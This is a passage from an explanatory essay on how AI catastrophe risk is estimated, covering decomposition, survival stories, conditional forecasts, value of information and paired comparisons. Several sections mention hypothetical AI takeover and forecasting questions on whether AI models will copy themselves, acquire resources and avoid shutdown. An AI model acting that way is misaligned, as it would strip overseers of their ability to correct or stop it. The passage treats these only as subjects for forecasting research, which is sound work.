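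Carlsmith replies that a single direct question has the opposite weakness, because someone who imagines a vivid catastrophe may forget how many separate things have to go wrong first. A bias in one method doesn't show that another method is better, and some events do require many conditions. He also reworked his argument into a three-step version and into versions that asked for the chance of avoiding each step, and all gave about 5%. He admits this was a weak check, because he had grown used to thinking in six steps and tried to keep his answers consistent. A better test would randomly assign people to versions with three, six or ten steps and compare their overall probabilities.

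*'Dissolving' AI Risk*, by Bates (pen name Froolow), provides some evidence of how far direct estimates differ from those made by multiplying the probabilities of the steps. Bates surveyed 42 people who follow the debate about AI risk. They answered questions based on Carlsmith's steps and also directly estimated how likely an out-of-control AI was to cause a catastrophe if people invented artificial general intelligence.

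| | Direct estimate | Product of the average answers to each step |
|---|---|---|
| All 42 respondents | 23.2% | 18.7% |
| 14 self-described experts | 39.1% | 29.6% |

The products are lower than the direct estimates, as expected if the objection is right, but only by about a fifth in one case and a quarter in the other. The direct answers may also have included dangers that the steps left out.

The superforecasters' fivefold gap looks more serious, but part of it could come from multiplying medians. Suppose one person gives two steps probabilities of 10% and 90%, a second gives 20% and 20%, and a third gives 90% and 10%. The median for each step is 20%, so multiplying the medians gives 4%. But the three people's own products are 9%, 4% and 9%, and the median of those is 9%. With other answers, multiplying the medians can give the higher figure.

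The fallacy is a real risk, and the few available comparisons are consistent with it. But they don't show that the direct answer is right or support any particular correction to Carlsmith's 5%. A person who gets 5% from steps and 15% from a direct question knows that at least one answer needs more thought. She could start by asking which step she would raise to make the two answers agree.

### Starting from survival

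The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Survival Stories*, ask how humanity might survive instead of how AI might destroy it. They describe four main ways:

- Technical plateau: the science proves too hard, and nobody can build extremely powerful AI.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would lead to it.
- Alignment: people build extremely powerful AI, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity.
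- Oversight: people reliably detect and disable any system that has such a goal.

Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. The calculation therefore multiplies the probability that each one fails, given that the earlier ones have failed. Someone who gives each story a 50% chance of success gets a 6.25% chance of destruction. With 10% for each the result is 66%, and with 90% for each it is 0.01%. (The paper mistakenly says that the person at 90% thinks survival 6,561 times likelier than the person at 10% does. It is destruction whose probability differs by that factor. Their chances of survival are 99.99% and 34%.)

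Cappelen and his co-authors think all four stories face serious obstacles, so giving each a 90% chance would be far too confident. They conclude that the risk is significant, at least 5%. Someone who gives the two plateaus a combined chance of 80% has to give alignment and oversight a combined chance of at least 75% to keep the risk at or below 5%.

They also say that their approach shifts the burden of proof to people who expect humanity to survive. It probably does change the conversation, because "AI might take over" sounds less speculative once someone has to explain what will prevent it. But their arithmetic has the same structure as Carlsmith's, since destruction still requires several failures in a row. Each added survival story lowers the probability of destruction, so a fifth story with a 50% chance would cut the 6.25% to 3.1%.

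The estimate changes much more if survival, rather than catastrophe, requires several things to happen in a row. Soares thinks this is the more natural way to divide the problem. Lifland compares the problem to a board game in which players aim for a position they can win from. He thinks humanity has to reach a state in which nobody will deploy an AI system that takes over, and that people who ask only whether a particular system will cause a disaster tend to forget how many developers there may be.

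Suppose someone is inclined to answer 70% to anything that sounds likely but uncertain. If she considers four things that must all go wrong for a catastrophe to happen, multiplying her answers gives a 24% chance of catastrophe. If she considers four things that must all go right for humanity to survive, she gets a 24% chance of survival and so a 76% chance of catastrophe. Both lists could be accurate, and consistent answers would give the same probability of catastrophe from each. To be consistent, she would have to notice the contradiction and change some of her answers.

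The choice of split should depend on the facts. A worldwide ban that worked would be enough by itself to prevent catastrophe, so it makes sense to treat a ban as one of several chances to survive. But if a single reckless developer can cause a catastrophe, every developer has to deploy safely. If ten developers each have a 95% chance of avoiding disaster, and their results are independent, the chance that all ten succeed is about 60%.

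The estimates from survival stories also cover a much longer period than Carlsmith's. Cappelen and his co-authors consider the next few thousand years, over which even a small yearly risk accumulates. At 0.1% a year, the chance of at least one failure in 1,000 years is 63%. This is one reason they doubt that oversight could protect humanity for so long. The longer period also means that a result of 6.25% from their method isn't directly comparable with Carlsmith's 5% by 2070. Their definition of destruction differs from his too. It includes a loss of autonomy so severe that people can't make meaningful choices, but not AI systems taking political control alone.

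The stories do help people choose policies. Someone who relies on oversight should want to prevent every AI accident, but someone who thinks a ban is the best hope has reason to care about what happens after an accident, because a frightening one might persuade governments to stop the research.

### Listing causes can raise or lower an estimate

Carlsmith's steps must all happen. Another kind of decomposition lists different causes of the same outcome, such as an AI-designed virus, a war between automated armies and an AI takeover. If the causes don't overlap, their probabilities should add up to the total.

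People's answers often don't add up this way. Amos Tversky and the psychologist Derek Koehler explained why in 1994 with *support theory*, which holds that people judge an event by its description and that a more detailed description brings more reasons to mind. In one of their experiments, students gave a 58% chance that a randomly chosen death was due to natural causes. Other students gave separate probabilities for heart disease, cancer and all other natural causes, and these probabilities added up to 73%.

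A survey that asked separately about AI catastrophe through a virus, a war, a takeover and "anything else" would probably produce a higher total than one that asked a single question about AI catastrophe. The list could make the total more accurate by reminding people of real dangers, or less accurate by leading them to give every item a few per cent just because it was listed.

Leaving items off a list can also distort answers. In a 1978 experiment, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of reasons a car might not start. When the researchers removed several major causes, people assigned only a small part of those causes' probability to "all other problems". Someone who reads a list of ways AI could cause a catastrophe may likewise pay too little attention to ways that aren't on it.

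More recent experiments found that a list of causes can make an outcome seem *less* likely. Uma Karmarkar and Daniella Kupor called this the unlikelihood effect and reported it in 13 experiments. Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves (2024) describe the first in *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect*. All participants read that people had a 58% chance of getting a flea bite that causes an infection. One group read that a single species of flea was responsible for the whole 58%, and the other read that seven species were each responsible for around 8%. The group that read about seven species judged the infection less likely, although the total was the same. Karmarkar and Kupor proposed that the low numbers prompted people to think of the infection as unlikely.

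Ingendahl and his co-authors reanalysed the data and found that most people who saw the list gave answers close to 58%, while a minority gave very low ones. They then repeated the first experiment with 200 people and asked them to explain their answers. Some had averaged the probabilities instead of adding them. People whose explanation mentioned the 58% showed no effect, while those who didn't mention it showed a strong one.

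The team also tested ways to reduce the effect. A pie chart made it much weaker, and giving people a similar arithmetic problem beforehand removed it. But these aids worked less well in other scenarios. In one, people read 21 probabilities between 2% and 8% that added up to 96%, without seeing the total. A large effect remained even with a pie chart, and only eight of the people who saw the list later gave the correct total.

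These results don't contradict support theory, because the tasks are different. Tversky and Koehler asked students for a probability for each cause, then added up the answers. Thinking about each cause brings reasons to mind. Karmarkar and Kupor gave people the probabilities and asked for an impression of the total, a task in which some people lose track of the sum.

Both effects could occur in the same debate about AI. An expert who estimates five dangers separately may arrive at a higher total than if she had estimated it directly. If she publishes a report that gives each danger 2%, some readers may conclude that the total risk is about 2%, when it is 10%. She should state the total next to the five estimates.

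### Whether decomposition improves accuracy

Psychologists have tested decomposition mainly on quantities they could look up. Scott Armstrong, William Denniston and Matt Gordon published one of the first tests in 1975. One of their questions was how many packs of Polaroid colour film Americans had used in 1970. Some people guessed the total directly, while others estimated figures such as the number of families, the share who owned a Polaroid camera and the number of packs each family used. Decomposition improved accuracy, especially on questions people knew little about.

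Donald MacGregor and Armstrong found in *Judgmental Decomposition* (1994) that estimating a quantity by multiplying its parts improved estimates when the quantity was extreme and people were very uncertain about it. For other quantities, it often made estimates worse.

Decomposition helped people estimate national sales of Polaroid film because they know more about families and cameras than about film sales. It isn't clear that anyone knows more about Carlsmith's step 5 than about the overall danger, so the uncertainty about an AI catastrophe may not be a good enough reason to use the method. The film question also had a definite answer, and its parts didn't depend on one another in the way that Carlsmith's steps do.

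Errors in the steps can also build up. Suppose each of six estimates is typically too high or too low by a factor of 1.5. If the errors are independent, some will cancel, and the product will typically be wrong by a factor of about 2.7. If they all go in the same direction, it will be wrong by a factor of about 11. Decomposition improves accuracy only if a direct guess would have been further off than the product.

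The tests therefore give no good reason to prefer a p(doom) just because someone calculated it from steps. Decomposition is more useful in this field for revealing disagreements, such as the superforecasters' pessimism about the early steps and optimism about the later ones.

### Uncertainty about the steps

Carlsmith used one number for each step. Bates, in an essay entered in a contest run by the Future Fund, a charitable fund, argues that this hides how unsure people are about each step. When several uncertain numbers are multiplied together, a single low one is enough to make the result low, so low-risk results should be more common than most people expect.

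The essay uses the survey of 42 people to simulate many synthetic forecasts, each with its own set of answers to the steps. The risk was below 1% in about a third of these forecasts, below 3% in more than half, and above 35% in about 8%. Bates's headline figure was 1.6%, based on the geometric mean of the odds, a kind of average that gives more weight to very low probabilities than the ordinary average does. The ordinary average of the same forecasts was 9.65%.

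To see why the two averages differ, suppose a catastrophe requires three steps, and each step's probability is equally likely to be 10% or 90%. If the steps are independent, there are eight equally likely combinations of these probabilities.

| Steps at 90% | Number of combinations | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.1% |
| One | 3 | 0.9% |
| Two | 3 | 8.1% |
| Three | 1 | 73% |

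Half of the combinations have a risk below 1%, so Bates is right that most possible worlds can be fairly safe. But the ordinary average is 12.5%, the same as using 50% for each step. Uncertainty about the steps concentrates most of the danger in one combination out of eight without lowering the overall probability.

For a decision that can't wait, the ordinary average is the right figure. One of Bates's critics gave the example of a bet whose chance of winning is equally likely to be 1% or 49%. The overall chance of winning is 25%, so the bet is worth taking if a win pays $80 and a loss costs $20. Someone who used the geometric mean of the odds would put the chance at about 10% and turn the bet down.

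Bates replied that the choice of average matters less than the whole range of results. If researchers can find out whether the world is dangerous before governments have to act, governments can save their most expensive measures for a world that needs them. Bates recommends more research into questions such as whether alignment will be easy, because the answers would best distinguish safe worlds from dangerous ones.

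A deeper problem is that the range comes from disagreement among the 42 people surveyed, but Bates treats it as one person's uncertainty. In the three-step example, the 10% and 90% could come from optimists who give every step 10% and pessimists who give every step 90%. The optimists' p(doom) is then 0.1% and the pessimists' is 73%. A reader who thinks both groups are equally likely to be right should put p(doom) at 36.5%.

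A simulation that draws each step's answer separately would miss this. Six of its eight combinations would mix an optimist's answers with a pessimist's, producing forecasts of 0.9% or 8.1% that no one in either group believes. The average would drop from 36.5% to 12.5% only because the simulation ignored the correlation between each person's answers. This repeats the first part of the multiple-stage fallacy, since people who think AI is hard to control at one step tend to think so at the next, often for the same reason.

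Even if a simulation kept each person's answers together, the range would still depend on who took the survey. Adding ten people like Thorstad would make low-risk worlds look more common, though only the list of respondents would have changed.

### Parts that surveys don't measure

Economists need separate probabilities to compare the welfare that people could expect in different futures. Growiec and Prettner (2026) make this comparison in *The Economics of p(doom)*, first released in 2025. They ask how much existential risk a planner acting for all of humanity should accept in return for faster growth. Their scenarios depend on whether *transformative AI* (AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people) arrives, whether it takes over the main decisions in society, whether its goals fit human flourishing and whether extinction follows.

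They don't count a takeover as a catastrophe in itself. In their best scenario, AI takes over and uses its power to make people vastly richer. Carlsmith's six steps don't include this outcome, because he considers only disempowerment that humans didn't intend, and he gives that a 95% chance of being a catastrophe. The same probability of takeover could therefore have very different values under the two approaches.

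Existing surveys don't help much in estimating the four parts. The AI Impacts question, for example, doesn't separate extinction from disempowerment. Researchers would have to ask for the chance that transformative AI takes over if it arrives, the chance that its goals are harmful if it takes over, and the chance of extinction if it takes over with harmful goals.

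## Forecasts under stated conditions

Carlsmith multiplied his steps because his kind of catastrophe needs all of them. Forecasters can also divide the future into alternative scenarios, only one of which will happen, and estimate the risk in each. The overall probability is then a weighted average:

P(catastrophe) = P(A) × P(catastrophe if A) + P(B) × P(catastrophe if B) + …

A, B and so on must not overlap and must together cover every possibility. Each "if" probability is a *conditional forecast*, a probability given on the assumption that some other stated event or scenario occurs.

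Suppose three people consider only whether AI progress over the next few years will be fast or slow.

| Person | Chance of fast progress | Risk if fast | Risk if slow | p(doom) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 80% | 12% | 2% | 10% |
| Emil | 20% | 12% | 2% | 4% |
| Farah | 20% | 42% | 2% | 10% |

Dana and Emil disagree only about how fast AI will progress. If progress turns out to be fast, both will put p(doom) at 12%. Dana and Farah have the same p(doom) today, but fast progress would leave them 30 percentage points apart, because they disagree about how dangerous fast progress is. An interviewer who asked only for the overall number would group Dana with Farah rather than with Emil, who agrees with Dana about the danger.

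In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists, AI company staff, policy researchers and superforecasters how likely slow, moderate and rapid AI progress were by 2030, and what would happen to US growth and employment in each case. The average economist gave a 61.4% chance to moderate or rapid progress. The researchers attributed most of the experts' disagreement about the long run to different views of what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less to different views of how soon it would arrive. The same could be true of disagreement about p(doom), but economic results don't establish that.

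### Slow and rapid progress

LEAP's ninth wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, applied the method to catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) defines this as an event that AI directly causes and that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The table shows the median expert's conditional forecasts alongside the panel's unconditional estimates from the same weeks.

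| Deadline | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid | No condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 0.3% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 2% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5% |

In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks. Karger and colleagues used scenarios with the same names and described them more fully. In their slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person a day. In their moderate scenario it can do almost all such jobs that take five days, and in their rapid one it outperforms every freelance software engineer and can shorten years of research to months or days. These scenarios describe what AI can do at a human's cost and reliability, not how widely people use it. None of them has AI progress stopping, so a respondent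 who expects that has to choose "slow" as the closest match.

Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would reach the 10% threshold. Some expected smaller disasters to frighten governments into protective measures first.

The institute also asked about a catastrophe of the same size from any cause, which the median expert put at 15% by 2100 under rapid progress. The researchers divided each expert's probability for AI by that expert's probability for all causes. The median share was 67% under rapid progress and about 30% under slow progress. Experts who gave AI a high share argued that it is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that one without AI is hard to imagine. On that view, much of the 67% could come from wars and epidemics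 in which AI played a part. Others thought the dangers that don't involve AI were substantial.

The panel considers smaller disasters far more likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by the end of 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. Superforecasters said 70% and the public 35%. Experts and superforecasters both thought that if such an event happens, it is as likely to come by 2035 as after.

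### Putting the parts back together

To combine the conditional figures into one number, a reader has to assign a probability to each rate of progress. Suppose these are 40% for slow, 35% for moderate and 25% for rapid, and that the risk by 2100 under moderate progress is 5%, between the other two. The overall risk is then 0.4 × 2% + 0.35 × 5% + 0.25 × 10%, or about 5%. This matches the panel's unconditional answer, but other probabilities would also match it.

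The probabilities given to the three scenarios can change while the conditional forecasts stay the same. Since the panel answered, AI agents have found a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which does not fit well with a future where AI is only a capable assistant. Someone who responds by moving to 10% for slow, 40% for moderate and 50% for rapid progress should raise their estimate of the overall risk to 7.2%. Anyone who accepts the three conditional forecasts must put the overall risk between 2% and 10%, whatever progress they expect by 2030. Someone who puts it at 0.1% or 50% must hold a different view of the danger or of what happens after 2030.

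The calculation has the same weakness as multiplying the superforecasters' medians for Carlsmith's steps, because medians of different questions can be inconsistent with each other. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) describes a 2023 project with 22 people who disagreed about AI risk. One question was whether evaluators would find by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Among the participants most worried about AI, the median p(doom) was 20% if the answer was yes and 12% if it was no. An overall probability consistent with those two numbers would lie between them, but the same group's median with no condition was 25% at the start of the project. The researchers had calculated each person's "no" figure from that person's other answers, so individuals weren't contradicting themselves. To avoid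 the problem with LEAP, the institute would have to combine each panelist's own weights and risks before taking a median.

The conditional forecasts also do not show that speed causes the extra risk. A reckless race between companies could both speed up AI and make it more dangerous, while speed itself made no difference to the risk. If the risk were 11% with a race and 1% without one, and a race occurred in 90% of rapid futures but only 10% of slow ones, the conditional forecasts would be 10% for rapid progress and 2% for slow progress, as in LEAP. Slowing AI down without ending the race would then not reduce the risk.

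Respondents may also differ in how they read "conditional on". Rosenberg and colleagues point out that the phrase can refer to the effect of an event alone, or to everything a forecaster would infer from learning that the event had happened. They think most of their participants read it the second way. A forecaster who does so could believe that new AI regulations reduce the risk and still give a higher p(doom) if governments pass them, because governments might pass them only after something alarming had happened.

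The distinction matters to anyone who uses LEAP's figures to argue for slowing AI down. In the panel's next wave, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert forecast 500,000 deaths a year from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 if progress is rapid, and 1.65 million if it is slow. If speed is responsible for both this difference and the difference in catastrophe risk, slowing down would reduce the risk of catastrophe but result in more than a million additional deaths from these diseases in 2050. Treating the link as causal for one outcome and as a coincidence for the other would be inconsistent unless there were a reason to do so.

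Conditional forecasts are also harder to grade than ordinary forecasts, because they can be checked only if their condition comes true. In the ninth wave, the median forecast of the cybercrime losses that Americans will report to the FBI in 2031 was $46 billion under slow progress and $70 billion under rapid progress. The FBI's figure can be used to check at most one of these forecasts.

### What an answer is worth

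Researchers can also condition a forecast on a single event that people can observe soon, but choosing the event is difficult. Avital Morris, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute after the XPT, noted that experts and superforecasters often agreed on the tournament's short-run questions but disagreed strongly about the long-run risks those questions were meant to predict.

The institute now measures how useful a question is by its *value of information*, which is how much a forecaster expects to learn about the catastrophe from the answer. A question is useful if the forecaster is unsure of the answer and would change their forecast on learning it. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of Alice, whose p(doom) is 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. If it does, her p(doom) will rise to 28%. If it doesn't, her p(doom) must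 fall to 15.7%, because the average of the two figures, weighted by how likely she thinks each outcome is, has to equal her current 20%.

The measure is based on the logarithmic score. A forecaster with a credence of *p* expects a score of *p* ln *p* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*), and the best possible score is zero.

| What Alice knows | Chance of this | Her p(doom) | Score she expects |
|---|---|---|---|
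| Nothing new | – | 20% | −0.500 |
| AI has copied itself and avoided shutdown | 35% | 28% | −0.593 |
| It hasn't | 65% | 15.7% | −0.435 |

The average of the last two scores, weighted by their probabilities, is −0.490, so learning the answer would improve her expected score by 0.010. Knowing for certain whether the catastrophe will happen would improve it by 0.500, so this question provides about 2% of that improvement. That share is small, but it is similar to the share provided by the questions that the worried participants in the 2023 project found most informative.

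A dramatic event can have a low value of information if it is unlikely. The sceptics in that project said that two incidents in which AI killed large and increasing numbers of people by 2030 would raise their median p(doom) from 0.1% to 1.3%. But they put the chance of such incidents at only about one in 400, so they expected to learn almost nothing from watching for them. Rosenberg and colleagues call such events *red flags*. A government might reasonably watch for them anyway, because it would need to know at once if one occurred.

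The measure also depends on the person's starting probability. Someone who starts at 0.1% is already nearly certain, so even the oracle would improve their expected score by only 0.008. The institute therefore reports each question's value as a percentage of the most that person could learn.

### Asking experts for better questions

In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested whether interviews could produce more informative questions than the ones people were already forecasting. They interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Every interviewee stated a probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then named events that would change it, usually at three successive dates. Each event had to be at least 10% likely, given the ones before it. The result is a *conditional tree*, a diagram showing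 how much each possible event would raise or lower the probability of extinction. The researchers promised $1,000 to interviewees whose ideas led to the most valuable questions.

The team turned the ideas from the interviews into 75 questions precise enough to settle later. Eight superforecasters estimated how likely the event in each question was and how it would change their p(doom). The team then compared 13 of these questions with ten of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites. Nine of the 13 had a higher value of information than all ten popular questions. Among questions with a 2030 deadline, those from the interviews were nine times as informative on average as the popular ones. A difference that large would occur by chance about one time in 40. Among questions with later deadlines, they were eleven times as informative, but the data were too noisy to rule out chance.

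The most informative question, worth 6.3% of the oracle, was whether AI would cause deaths on a large scale by 2050 and the response would be ineffectual. The second, worth 3.6%, was whether AI systems would take away basic rights from part of a country's population by 2030, for example by freezing the assets of at least 1% of people for over a year. The most informative of the popular questions was worth only 0.28%, followed closely by a bet between Ray Kurzweil and Mitch Kapor on whether a computer will pass the Turing test.

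The comparison is a little unfair to the websites, whose users mostly pick questions that interest them for their own sake. The top-scoring question did well partly because it is so close to the catastrophe itself. By the time people learned that AI had killed many thousands and that nobody had responded effectively, it might be too late to prevent much. The 2030 question is therefore probably more useful to a government, though it is less useful to a forecaster.

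The scores are also eight people's predictions of how they would change their own estimates. These superforecasters were relatively sceptical about AI risk, and they made some of their estimates in under a minute. Experts, who were mostly much more worried, seemed to care more about advanced capabilities and about whether developers had succeeded in aligning AI. Once the 2030 questions have answers, the researchers can check whether people change their estimates as they said they would.

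### A concerned group and a sceptical group

The 2023 project that Rosenberg and colleagues describe was an *adversarial collaboration*, in which people who disagree work together to find out why and to agree on what evidence would change their minds. Some readers of the XPT had suspected that superforecasters gave low estimates because they had never properly engaged with the arguments. The institute recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the probability of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. It also recruited 11 concerned participants, who were AI safety researchers and other researchers familiar with AI. To find this second group, it started from recommendations by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project.

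The participants had eight weeks, in April and May 2023. The median sceptic spent 80 hours and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics read a series of essays on the case for worrying about AI and could question specialists, including some from DeepMind. Every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, in which both tried to summarise the other's view and then looked for *cruxes*, questions whose answers by 2030 would change their p(doom). The participants and researchers produced about 250 ideas for cruxes. The researchers asked everyone to answer 33 of the most promising, spending about ten minutes on each, and four in more depth.

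Catastrophe meant extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The median estimate fell from 25% to 20% among concerned participants and rose from 0.10% to 0.12% among sceptics. Little of this small convergence came from debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4.

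Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap. When the researchers asked for the best arguments on each side, the two groups' lists largely matched. Both knew, for example, that sceptics think killing everyone is very hard, and that the concerned group thinks alignment is a difficult, unsolved technical problem. But a few participants still felt misunderstood, and someone can list an argument without seeing why others find it convincing.

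The strict definition of catastrophe explains only part of the gap between the two groups' forecasts. When the researchers asked instead about AI killing more than 60% of people within five years, the sceptics' median rose to 1%, but the concerned group's was 32%.

The crux that did most to bring people together was the question about AI copying itself, acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown. It was the best available for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant. For the typical pair, whom the researchers call Blake and Yael, the effect was small. Blake's p(doom) was 0.2% and Yael's was 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 points. If the answer is yes, Yael will go to 30.5% while Blake barely moves, and the gap will *grow* to about 30 points. If it is no, Yael will drop to 19.4% and the gap will shrink to about 19. The researchers combined the pair's forecasts into a 22%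 chance of yes, which makes the expected gap 21.7 points, one point less than before. (Rosenberg and colleagues report 1.2 points, apparently because they measured the improvement on a logarithmic scale and applied the percentage to the original gap.)

An outside observer could learn more from this question than the participants expected to. The concerned group's median probability of a yes was 25% and the sceptics' was 1%, so a yes would multiply the odds in favour of the concerned group's expectations by 25. A no would multiply them by about 0.76 (0.75/0.99). But people can agree that an event has happened and still disagree about what it means. Someone who expects dangerous AI may imagine a system that resists a powerful government's attempt to turn it off, while a sceptic may imagine a harmless demonstration that technically satisfies the wording.

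Several popular topics were poor cruxes. Faster US economic growth and compulsory testing of AI models would not have changed the median person's estimate in either group. Progress in mathematics was only a slightly better crux. The median concerned participant gave a 10% chance that AI would solve novel mathematical problems by 2030, and the median sceptic gave 20%. Neither group expected to become much more worried if AI succeeded, which suggests that the mathematical breakthroughs of 2026, however surprising, shouldn't have changed many of these people's estimates by much.

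Each group's most informative question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. Concerned participants said their median would fall from 25% to 6% if at least three of five named alignment researchers, including Christiano, Soares and Nanda, halved their own estimates by 2030. The sceptics said this wouldn't affect them, but they would go from 0.1% to 1% if the median XPT superforecaster reached 5%. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants were probably treating their peers' changes of mind as a sign of new evidence and not just following the crowd, though nobody can learn from a question like this what the evidence would be.

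The two groups were closer on the distant future. Both thought it about 90% likely that by 2100 AI will exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. The concerned group gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics a 30% chance, of at least one of several very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, such as extinction, the loss of half the population or a collapse in human well-being. But when asked when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, the concerned group gave a median answer of 2045 and the sceptics gave 2450.

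The participants disagreed little about whether very capable AI is coming this century, and more about how quickly it would then gain power over people and whether society would respond in time. These disagreements reflected more general habits of thought. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. The concerned group started from the extinction of many large animals after humans arrived. No event before 2030 is likely to settle which is the better starting point.

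Because the institute chose participants for their disagreement, the size of the gap doesn't measure disagreement in the field as a whole. Most of the rankings of cruxes are also uncertain, since each group had only 11 people. The medians don't show how much evidence supports them, which is why CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk* recommends asking separately how strong the evidence is for and against a catastrophe. Some of the sceptics didn't find their own estimates reassuring. One considered 1% a high risk, and another thought that a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity called for the same policies as a 25% chance.

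## Comparing risks in pairs

Someone who can't decide whether the chance of extinction from AI is 1% or 25% may still be sure that it is higher than the chance of extinction from an asteroid. People may be more consistent in such comparisons than in stating probabilities. In the XPT's public survey, for example, the new response format changed the absolute size of people's estimates far more than their relative size. In *paired comparison*, researchers ask only which of two events is more likely, repeat the question for many pairs, and calculate probabilities from the answers.

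Much of the practical work on the method comes from nuclear safety. In *Procedures for Using Expert Judgment to Estimate Human Error Probabilities in Nuclear Power Plant Operations*, a manual for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Seaver and Stillwell (1983) argue that people are better at comparing events than at putting numbers on them, especially when the numbers are tiny. They cite a 1978 study by Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues, in which people could generally tell which of two causes of death was more common if one was at least twice as common as the other, but were not very good at estimating the ratio.

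### From choices to a scale

The psychologist Louis Thurstone supplied the theory in 1927 with his *law of comparative judgment*. He assumed that how likely an event seems to someone varies each time they think about it, following a bell curve around an average. A person comparing two events picks whichever seems more likely at that moment. Nearly everyone makes the same choice when the two averages are far apart, and people split more evenly as the averages get closer.

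In the simplest version, the impressions of all events vary independently and by the same amount. The probability that someone judges event *i* likelier than event *j* is then

P(*i* over *j*) = Φ(*s*ᵢ − *s*ⱼ)

where *s*ᵢ and *s*ⱼ are the events' scores and Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. Researchers observe the choices and run the formula backwards to find the scores.

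Suppose 100 experts compare an AI catastrophe with two events with known probabilities of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100. Of the 100, 93 judge the AI catastrophe likelier than the rarer event, and 69 judge the more common event likelier than the AI catastrophe. When they compare the two known events, 98 correctly choose the more common one. The 93% becomes a distance of 1.48, because 93% of a standard bell curve lies below 1.48. In the same way, 69% becomes 0.50 and 98% becomes 2.05. Each event's score is the average of its distances from all the events, including zero for itself.

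| Event | Distance from the 1 in 10,000 event | Distance from the AI catastrophe | Distance from the 1 in 100 event | Average | Score, counting from the rarest event |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 event | 0 | −1.48 | −2.05 | −1.18 | 0 |
| AI catastrophe | 1.48 | 0 | −0.50 | 0.33 | 1.5 |
| 1 in 100 event | 2.05 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.85 | 2.0 |

The *Bradley-Terry model*, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, does the same job with simpler arithmetic. It gives each event a positive strength *w*, and

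P(*i* over *j*) = *w*ᵢ / (*w*ᵢ + *w*ⱼ)

so the odds of choosing *i* over *j* are *w*ᵢ/*w*ⱼ. Chess ratings use nearly the same formula. The logarithm of an event's strength serves as its score, and in this example either model puts the AI catastrophe about three-quarters of the way from the rarer event to the more common one.

The scores measure how consistently people choose one event over another. A split of 93 to 7 gives the AI catastrophe about 13 times the strength of the rarer event, but the experts may not think it is 13 times as likely. If every expert put one event at 2% and another at 1.9%, all of them would choose the first, and both models would place the two events infinitely far apart. Seaver and Stillwell deal with unanimous choices by substituting a finite distance, such as 1.69 for a panel of ten. They also warn against pairing an error under normal stress with the same error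 under high stress, because everyone may choose the high-stress error even if the two probabilities are close.

The warning applies to many comparisons people might want to make about AI. For example, extinction by 2100 is at least as likely as extinction by 2050, and the method doesn't allow "equally likely" as an answer, so a careful expert will always choose the later deadline. That choice follows from logic alone and doesn't show how much risk falls between the two dates.

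### Reference events

Adding five to every score would leave all the predicted choices unchanged, so the scores cannot by themselves show whether an AI catastrophe is likely or very unlikely. Researchers need at least two reference events to convert scores into probabilities. They usually assume that the scale is *log-linear*, meaning that each step up the scale multiplies the probability by the same amount:

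log₁₀ *p* = *a* + *bs*

In the example, the reference events have scores of 0 and 2 and probabilities of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100, whose logarithms are −4 and −2. So *a* is −4 and *b* is 1, which means each point multiplies the probability by ten. The AI catastrophe's score of 1.5 gives a logarithm of −2.5, or a probability of about 0.3%.

This result depends on the reference events. The next table shows what happens if one of their probabilities is wrong by a factor of ten, both for the AI catastrophe and for an event whose score of 3 is outside the references' range.

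| True probabilities of the reference events | Event at 1.5 | Event at 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100, as assumed | 0.3% | 10% |
| 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 | 0.06% | 0.3% |
| 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 100 | 0.2% | 32% |

An error in a reference event leads to a smaller error in estimates between the references, but it can lead to a larger one beyond them. If the upper reference is wrong by a factor of ten, the estimate for the event at 3 is wrong by a factor of 32. A score of 4.5 would give a probability above 300%. Using the logarithm of the odds instead would lower that to about 76%, but researchers would still be assuming that the pattern continues where they have no reference event to check it.

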